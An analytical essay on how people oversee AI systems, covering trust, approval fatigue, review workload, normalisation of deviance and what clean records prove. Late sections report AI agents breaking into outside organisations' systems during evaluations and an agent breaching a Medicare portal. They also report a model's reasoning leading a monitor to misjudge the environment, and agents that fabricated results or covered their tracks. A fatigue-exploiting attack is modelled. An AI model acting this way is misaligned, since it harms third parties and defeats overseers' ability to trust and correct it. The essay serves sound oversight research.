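Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, concludes from the interviews and experiments that social and ethical considerations, along with the system's performance, influence how trust and reliance develop. That is a reason to let experts override a system, but their overrides can reflect prejudice as well as legitimate concerns.

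A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, a researcher who has studied the state's reform, told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. In the RAND analysis, racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often. A dispatcher who spares a tired driver and a judge who reads the same label differently by race are both using discretion, and they could have the same override rate.

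### When updates interrupt experience

The logistics experts' trust grew unevenly because the planner was inconsistent and the company frequently tried to improve it. According to *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, both made it harder for the experts to control the planner and understand what it was doing.

Improvements to a system can get in the way of trust, because much of what an experienced overseer knows is where the system goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. If the new version handles the troublesome depot correctly, the planner who keeps adding time to the system's plans for it is now introducing errors. The new version may also have started to mishandle a different depot, where she doesn't yet know to look.

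The tally can represent this if we let an update reduce the weight of all earlier experience. After 20 successes, the engineer in the earlier example had α = 22 and β = 2, a trust of 0.92, and one failure lowered it to 0.81. Suppose she decides after an update that her old record deserves only a quarter of its former weight. Her α and β shrink to 5.5 and 0.5, which leaves her trust at 0.92, but one failure now lowers it to 0.61. If updates keep arriving, her record never grows long enough to keep one failure from lowering her trust sharply. A questionnaire on the day after each update would miss this, because her trust is easier to lose after the update but stays the same until the system fails.

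Experts are often right to trust a system less after an update, since its track record belongs to an earlier version. But careful overseers must then relearn the system with each update, which takes time that their employers may not have planned for.

Updates do not always reduce reliance. The coding agents in Yu and colleagues' data also changed during 2025, and reviewers approved more of their work in the later half of their reviews. Perhaps those updates mostly removed errors, while the route planner's updates also changed its behavior in ways users had to work around. Reviewers may also not have noticed the updates. People who use a route planner will see that its routes changed overnight, but a reviewer who reads one pull request at a time has little to compare it with.

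### Students who had to make the code work

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at why people trust a system less. The study followed 71 computer science students on an advanced course at the University of California, San Diego. The students were learning to work on a large existing program, a simple code editor with about 23,500 lines. About half had never used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code, and 87% had never used it on a large code base.

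The students filled in the same questionnaire three times. They completed the first near the start of an 80-minute lecture, in which the instructor explained how such assistants work, demonstrated Copilot's features and deliberately showed it making mistakes. They also tried Copilot on a short task, and completed the second questionnaire about an hour after the first. Each student then had a ten-day project to add a menu option, using Copilot, that jumps from a function's name to its definition in the code. They completed the third questionnaire when they handed in the project.

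After the lecture, 49.3% of the students said their trust had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. After the project, 39.4% reported an increase and 36.6% a decrease. Decreases were more than twice as common after the longer period of use, though increases still slightly outnumbered them, by 28 students to 26. Of the 35 students whose trust had increased during the lecture, 17 reported a further increase after the project and 14 reported a decrease.

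Shah and colleagues report that this shift between the two periods was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The p-value is approximate because they used a test meant for two separate groups, but the same 71 students answered in both periods.

The questionnaire asked how far students agreed with six statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for five of them were:

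| Statement | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know what will happen next time because I understand how Copilot behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I have a personal preference for using Copilot | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I trust its output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

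Ratings for predictability and preference rose significantly during the lecture, and the rating for competence rose significantly during the project. No other change between consecutive questionnaires was statistically significant.

Half of the students reported that their trust had increased during the lecture, even though their average trust in Copilot's output fell slightly and their overall trust barely changed. The students had mainly become more confident that they understood the tool, and some may have described that as trusting it more. They may also have given the answer they thought their instructor expected after a lecture on Copilot. A researcher who only asked the students whether their trust had changed would have reported a much larger effect than one who compared their ratings.

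The students' explanations are more informative. Among those whose trust fell after the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code and 31% said that Copilot could not locate the right part of the program. One student gave it the entire code base, but it failed to identify the file that controlled the menu: "I had to go and find it myself". Among those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code. Over a third of all students, including 29% of those whose trust rose, wrote that a competent programmer had to do part of the work by hand.

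Different experiences on the same project therefore seem to have shifted students' trust in different directions. We would expect this if they were learning from results, but it doesn't establish that their trust had become better calibrated, because the study did not compare each student's trust with how often Copilot had been right for that student. Shah and colleagues also left out acceptance rates, so we don't know whether the students who trusted Copilot less also checked it more. Ten days of coursework by students who were mostly new to the tool also differs greatly from a year of professional review.

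### Why reliance fell here and grew elsewhere

The students could hardly miss Copilot's mistakes, because they could run the menu option and see within minutes whether it worked. The reviewers of agent-written code had no such test, and a fault they approved might surface months later as a bug report to someone else. Drivers who looked away from the road usually suffered no consequences, so they came to believe that looking away was safe.

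The logistics experts came to trust their planner despite seeing plenty of flaws, so visible errors do not always lower trust. Prompt feedback makes trust more likely to follow the system's performance, whether up or down. How strongly people react may also depend on what they think produced the error. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report that managers who forecast customer demand responded more strongly to errors from an AI system than to those from a traditional model with identical performance, making larger adjustments when the AI did badly. Performance was still the main influence on their decisions, so the AI label seems to have strengthened an existing response to errors.

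The effect of personal accountability is harder to assess, because it can increase or reduce reliance. High stakes alone did not keep the drivers careful. It may matter more which mistake others will notice and blame. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can end up in the newspaper if that person commits a crime, while hardly anyone will hear about a person she jails needlessly, so she has a reason to override the system. A code reviewer has a reason to accept the system's work, because her colleagues will complain that afternoon if she sends back good code, but it may be months before anyone traces a fault she approved back to her.

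Overruling the system also takes more effort in some jobs than in others. Setting bail takes a judge about as long as ordering release, so overruling the score takes no extra work. A reviewer who rejects a change has to read it, find something wrong and explain what she wants instead, so approving it is easier when she is short of time. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time across judges, planners and programmers, so their relative importance is uncertain. Together, they make it less surprising that experience had such different effects.

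Experts can also rely on a system less without scrutinizing it more. Clinicians who dismiss an alert because they have seen it hundreds of times don't examine it at all. A judge who sets money bail out of habit may think as little about the score as a reviewer who approves every change thinks about the code.

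## How do time pressure and organisational rules change what overseers check?

An overseer who is short of time may check less even if her opinion of the system never changes. If an engineer receives 300 approval requests in an eight-hour day and does nothing else, she has an average of 96 seconds for each. If a proper review takes five minutes, she can properly review at most 96 requests. The other 204 get a glance or nothing, even if she distrusts the agent.

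If *N* requests arrive, a proper review takes *t* minutes and she has *T* minutes for reviewing, the share she can review properly is at most

*T / (N · t)*

Once an engineer can't properly review every change, the share she can review halves whenever the number of requests doubles. Most engineers also have other work. If the engineer from the first example had two hours a day for reviewing, she could properly review 24 changes. If she was already using all her review time in the first week, a queue three times as long would cut her coverage to a third of what it was.

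How she spends the time still matters. Suppose 9 of the 300 changes contain a fault and a five-minute review catches 80% of faults. The other assumptions in this table are also only illustrations:

| How she spends the day | Faults she can expect to catch, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Five minutes each on 96 changes picked at random | 2.3 |
| 96 seconds on every change, which catches 30% of faults | 2.7 |
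| Five minutes each on the 96 riskiest changes, which contain 6 of the faults | 4.8 |

Knowing where the agent tends to fail doubles the number of faults she catches here, so experience is especially valuable when time is short. But even with the best of these plans, she misses about four faults.

### Approval fatigue

The arithmetic holds only if her last review of the day is as good as her first. Approval fatigue means approving requests with less and less scrutiny because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to repeatedly clicking "approve" and reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic introduced auto mode, its automated alternative to these prompts, in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from the company's August announcement.

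Taken at face value, the two figures mean that refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. That is weak evidence of growing fatigue, because Anthropic does not explain how it counted either figure, the agent may have improved, and some users had moved to auto mode in between.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether. Someone who writes such a rule when busy may still not see that kind of prompt months later, when they have more time.

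The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covered 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff had similarly disabled or avoided alarms on purpose because earlier ones had worn them out.

Fatigue builds up over a long run of requests and eases with rest, whereas a shortage of time ends as soon as the queue shrinks. Unlike fatigue, habituation can affect someone who is rested and has plenty of time.

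### Thousands of alerts a year

Clinicians have dealt with repeated prompts for much longer than programmers. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. From 2010 to mid-2013, the clinicians' electronic records showed them reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. In a typical year of the study, the median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and accepted 19.4%. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

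Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians ignored alerts because they had too much information to sort through or because they had grown used to a particular alert. The evidence favoured overload:

- For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder.
- For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year, they were 10% less likely to accept.
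- The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no significant difference.
- Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. It concerned flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

The 30% drop in acceptance with an extra reminder seems to reflect a fixed limit on how many reminders a clinician can act on per visit. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit and an acceptance rate of 19.4%, a clinician acts on about 0.6 reminders per visit. With one more reminder and a rate 30% lower, she still acts on about 0.6 (4.2 × 13.6%). The extra reminder has not led her to act on more reminders, and may have displaced another. This is a rough calculation from averages across clinicians, and those who received more reminders also had different patients.

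The researchers found no workload effect, but they didn't measure time pressure, which could still be harmful. A full-time doctor sees more patients in a year than a part-time one without being more rushed in any single visit. The researchers' test of habituation was also small. They cite a randomised trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so responses to a repeated alert can weaken in some settings.

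Dismissing an alert can be sensible, for example when it repeats a reminder about a vaccine the patient has already refused. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats for that patient. Ancker and colleagues did not review which overrides were appropriate, so the harm from the falling acceptance rate is unknown.

Overseers can also dismiss an important request because it arrives while they are trying to do something else. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart for a specific purpose, and said that updating the patient's resuscitation status "right then is not a priority".

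### Can more requests make a system less safe?

A company worried about a coding agent might require a person to approve everything it does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to argue that this could let more dangerous actions through. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on the number of requests *ℓ* she has already handled:

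*reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))*

Here *C* is the number of requests she can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share she catches then falls by two percentage points with each further request, reaching 20% at the 65th.

Sending too little to her leaves dangerous actions to the guard, which misses some. Sending too much tires her. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take and found the lowest number of misses somewhere in between:

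| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With *C* at 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer for approval, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests. By then the reviewer's reliability has dropped to about 60%, so the attack succeeds about 40% of the time.

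This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A real reviewer would see far fewer dangerous actions, and their rarity may affect her attention differently from volume.

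The basic point holds even without fatigue. Suppose 60 of the engineer's 300 requests carry real risk. If only those 60 reached her, she could review them all properly in five hours. If all 300 reach her and she can't tell which are risky without reading them, she properly reviews about 19 of the 60. A filter that found only half of the risky requests would raise that to 30. If the filter found fewer than about a third, she would do better picking requests at random from the full queue.

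### Checking in a hurry

People who use AI regularly say they check less when they are rushed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 such users, eight of them students, for *Looks Fine to Me*. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless", one said. Some knowingly checked less because they had decided a task wasn't worth more effort. Another thought that, when very busy, they might not notice they were checking less. The users also considered the stakes, and one working professional would not use AI output directly for high-priority work.

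Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the supplied tests did not catch. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Spending more time may have helped them find faults, but fixing a fault also takes time. The experiment did not vary the time available, so it can't separate these two explanations.

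People had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks that had a confidence rating. An overseer who feels sure of their work has little reason to ask for more time. But neither the interviews nor the experiment involved expert overseers or estimated how much a deadline would reduce a professional's checking.

### A target of twice the output

Deadlines and queues partly result from what an organisation asks for. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

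By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried a label marking them as AI-authored. Review changed too:

| | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
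| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

These figures are better evidence of reduced checking than the earlier approval rates. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read every line, but a pull request with no human review was not checked by a person at that stage. If the earlier shares apply to early 2025, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

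Individual reviewers did not necessarily become less careful. The median reviewer continued to write comments in about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Like the clinicians who acted on about 0.6 reminders per visit, reviewers seem to have done a fairly constant amount of detailed work as the number of reviews grew. We would expect this from people with no spare time, even if their trust in the agents had not changed.

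Another comparison fits a shortage of review capacity better than special trust in AI. Among pull requests with the same author, month and size of change, those labelled AI-authored received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, and were no less likely to get a human review. But the label may go with differences in the work that He and colleagues could not measure, and pull requests without it had become unusual by the end of the study.

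### Stable rates, fewer human checks

Despite the drop in human review, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that human review had been unnecessary, because developers undo a change only if they notice a fault and decide not to repair it instead. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same analysis. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones, and the records don't show which.

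The merge rate is even less informative about scrutiny. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more work, or authors may have abandoned more. A stable merge rate also means something different once automated approval has replaced some of the people who decided what to merge.

The target's effect on review is uncertain. Output hardly changed in the month of the announcement, then rose as individual developers started using AI and gained experience with it. The company also introduced AI review and, late in the study, automatic approval, so some of the drop in human checking was a policy decision rather than a lapse by tired reviewers. Because the study covered one company with unlimited AI budgets, other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on review.

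### Who pays for a check?

A target for merged pull requests rewards writing changes but not reviewing them. Every careful review takes time from the reviewer's own output, so checking can be against her interests even when it benefits her employer.

Suppose 1% of changes contain a fault, a ten-minute check catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault creates 50 hours of work for the company. Ignoring time lost to needless rejections, each check saves the company an average of 24 minutes, more than twice the time it takes. But if the reviewer expects to spend only one hour of her own time dealing with a missed fault, the check saves her an average of about half a minute, so she has a reason to skip it even if she knows the fault rate exactly.

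Blame can push a reviewer to approve or reject changes, depending on which mistakes others notice, as with Kentucky's judges. Approving is safer for her if her manager asks only about delays. But if the manager blames her for every fault, she will reject changes she hasn't had time to understand, and the queue will grow.

Managers usually see how many reviews someone has completed and how long they took. Unless someone rechecks a sample, a reviewer who reads the code and one who doesn't can have identical records for months. Even an organisation that can check its overseers may not do so, as an accident in Arizona showed.

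### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was running the test, and a trained operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

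Uber's car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. The system detected the woman it hit 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act instead.

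The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed near the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Lack of skill does not explain the failure. The NTSB ruled out the operator's driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, along with tiredness and intoxication. It named her distraction as the probable cause and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. It also found that Uber's decisions had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous:

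- **Staffing:** Uber had previously put two operators in each car but removed the second. A new display had made monitoring the system simpler, but the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching.
- **Backup systems:** Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them.
- **Supervision:** A camera recorded the operator, so managers could check afterwards whether operators followed the procedures. They rarely did.

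The last two decisions reinforced the effect of the first. A second operator could have corrected a lapse at once, and regular checks of the footage could have revealed a habit of inattention before it led to an accident. Without either, an operator could watch her phone through many uneventful laps and nobody would object. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

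### How a shortcut becomes the rule

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards because nothing bad has happened yet. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat more damage as an acceptable risk.

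Vaughan mainly describes engineers and managers following NASA's procedures, not knowingly breaking rules. Through those procedures, they came to officially classify the damage as acceptable. They then used each safe flight as evidence for the next decision to launch.

A run of good outcomes can be weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. Suppose a shortcut causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses and a team takes it 20 times a day. Over 250 working days, the team uses it 5,000 times and has a 61% chance of seeing no harm. By then the shortcut looks like good judgement, and new colleagues learn it as the normal way to work. The team now checks less than it did, although the newcomers' own behaviour and trust have not changed since they arrived.

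Uber's tests partly fit this account. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor rear-end collisions. A series of mild accidents can reassure a company that its safeguards are sufficient when it should prompt a closer look at them. As in Vaughan's account, Uber also removed the second operator by official decision, rather than through one employee's breach of the rules.

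The crash is stronger evidence that Uber supervised its operators weakly than that watching a phone had become accepted practice among them. It involved only one operator, and Uber rarely reviewed its footage, so the company had little chance of finding out whether others did the same.

The same process could occur in code review. A team might first accept an AI reviewer's approval alone for documentation changes, then for small bug fixes, and eventually for most changes. Each step may be reasonable if someone has measured what the AI reviewer misses, but it is normalisation of deviance if the team takes it only because nobody has complained about the previous one.

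### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
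- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Writing software does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk, so most companies that use one will not have to meet these requirements for it.

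Article 14 covers the design of the system more fully than the conditions in which people oversee it. An engineer with 300 requests a day could have a clear display, good training and a stop button, but only 96 seconds for each decision. The "support" that Article 26 requires could include enough time, but the Act sets no maximum workload or minimum time per decision. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

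When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second check helps most if the two people work independently and both have time to look. If they share a queue that neither can get through, each may approve the match believing the other has examined it.

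## Which failures can a good record hide?

An overseer with enough time and skill to check an AI system's outputs properly may still find nothing wrong for months. How far that record justifies her trust depends on how many outputs she checked, how she chose them and which faults she would have recognised.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the engineer checks *n* of her agent's actions, picked at random, and finds no failures. If each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about

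*3 / n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A system that failed more often would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. If she catches only a share *d* of the failures she looks at, the bound rises to 3 / (*n · d*). For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, the bound still allows a lot of failures:

| Clean checks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the record allows | The same, if she catches half of all failures |
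|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 6 |

These figures are limits, not predictions. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after a thousand clean checks would be about 0.1%, or 10 failures a day. But an overseer who wants to rule out 30 a day needs more than a thousand checks, and 10,000 checks at five minutes each would take about 21 weeks of full-time work.

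Reviewers may also catch fewer than half of all failures. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that catch rate, a thousand clean checks would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.2%, or 220 failures a day. The reviewer in the earlier calculation, who caught half of the errors and stopped after 49 clean checks, had ruled out only failure rates above about 12%.

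The formula also assumes that the checked actions are typical of the unchecked ones, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the overseer is equally likely to catch every kind of failure. A long record is most misleading when one of these assumptions is false.

### Rare errors with large costs

Even when all the assumptions hold, a record is mostly evidence about common failures, which may not be the ones that do the most damage. Suppose 1 change in 100 contains a fault that wastes 10 hours, and 1 in 20,000 contains a fault that wastes 10,000 hours. The common fault wastes an average of 6 minutes per change and the rare one 30 minutes, so the rare fault does five times as much damage overall. An engineer who reads a thousand changes will see about ten of the common faults, but has a 95% chance of never seeing the rare one.

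Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes failures about as rare as this. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. In 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models broke into the real systems of outside organisations, three in total.

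A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so sampling runs from every exercise might have worked better than sampling at random.

### Months before anyone noticed

Anthropic disclosed these break-ins on 30 July 2026. It later found a fourth. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had a comparable case in Australia, where an internal agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The developers found all of these incidents late:

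| | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | After August's discovery |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI's email then sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Only the first of these delays is evidence about detection.

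Two of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's case had also failed to detect the intrusion when the company reached them in July. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent accessed patient records.

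Both companies found the failures by deliberately searching old records. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that disclosure, the exercises might have kept their good record for longer.

None of these accounts shows that overseers' trust caused the delay. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises, and acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Too much trust in the system could explain the thin review, but so could having too many logs to read or not being responsible for reading them. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, and did not mention complacent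 staff.

The fourth incident shows that a search can also miss a failure because it leaves out the runs where the failure occurred. Anthropic's first scan used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Even a careful reading of the 141,006 runs would not have revealed a failure outside them. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

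That is only partly reassuring, because the bound depends on the share of incidents the scan catches as well as on the number of transcripts. A scan that catches only 70% of such incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

### New tasks and silent updates

A record describes only the tasks and the version of the system that produced it. If the developer replaces the model without telling anyone, the engineer will add her new checks to the old total. With 1,000 clean checks before the update and 50 after it, she might think she has ruled out failure rates above 0.3%, but the 50 checks on the new version rule out only rates above about 6%.

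More experience will eventually correct her, but it may take a while. Suppose the new version gets 2% of changes wrong, and the engineer checks five changes a day and catches half of the faults. On average, she will catch the first one after 20 working days. If the agent makes 100 changes a day, about 40 faulty ones will have arrived by then. She may also dismiss the one she catches as a slip because the agent's record has been good for so long.

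Versions of an AI model can differ a great deal. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. But models do not improve steadily. Anthropic found that its models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence had generally declined over time, yet Mythos 5 stood out as worse than the others. Someone extrapolating from earlier models would have expected Mythos 5 to do better than it did.

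The tasks can also change unnoticed. Anthropic audited its models' behaviour before release, and the audits gave no warning of anything so serious. The company had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope, so the audits could not show how the models would behave in one.

An overseer's own trust can cause this kind of change. An engineer whose agent has written good unit tests for a year may start giving it database migrations because of that record, although none of it concerns migrations. If she keeps extending the agent's work like this, the newest tasks will always be the ones its record covers least.

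### Errors that the reviewer shares

Some errors are invisible to the reviewer, no matter how many checks she makes. For such an error *d* is zero, so 3 / (*n · d*) gives no upper limit, however large *n* becomes. Each time she approves an output that contains one, she records it as a success.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in a study of 20 professionals at a large technology company. Each used the same AI agent and had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had used the task to assess job applicants. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information.

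On its own, the agent tended to make a circular mistake called label leakage. For example, it might label employees who work long hours and attend few meetings as likely leavers, then train a model to predict those labels from hours and meetings. Such a model can score above 90% accuracy just by reproducing the definition, even though it has learned nothing about who actually leaves.

Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed. Four of the 11 were data science experts by the study's measure. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, both professional data scientists.

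AI checks did not reliably catch the leakage. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent to check its notebook against the task's requirements. Both notebooks were complete but still contained the leakage. Ma and colleagues drafted the grades with a model from another developer, and it also sometimes missed the problem. Two human graders with data-science expertise corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on this point.

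Anthropic found a similar weakness in automated monitoring. In its tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and so nothing real was at risk. Other safeguards, including monitors that can block actions as they happen, would have caught the incident.

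If a human and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of faults independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20% do. A clean record doesn't reveal which is the case. Experience with the system can make shared misses more likely, because people may come to think as it does. In the credit-rating studies described earlier, participants' first estimates moved towards the system's recommendations over 30 rounds.

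### Fluent and agreeable output

A flaw is easier to miss in polished work. The notebooks in Ma's study had working code, charts and an impressive accuracy figure, and participants who only read them learned little about their faults. One designer who read the agent's work closely said she did not understand it and could not "really pick out issues". Her notebook scored 38% for validity, and so did the notebook of another participant who tried to read line by line.

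After the main task, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most found the errors stated openly in the text, and 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product it was studying. But none noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations were practically zero, an error they could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers. A reviewer who checks whether an agent's summary makes sense, without comparing it with the code, could approve false summaries for months.

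The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. If an overseer's record consists of what an agent reported about its own work, that record may be clean because the reports are wrong.

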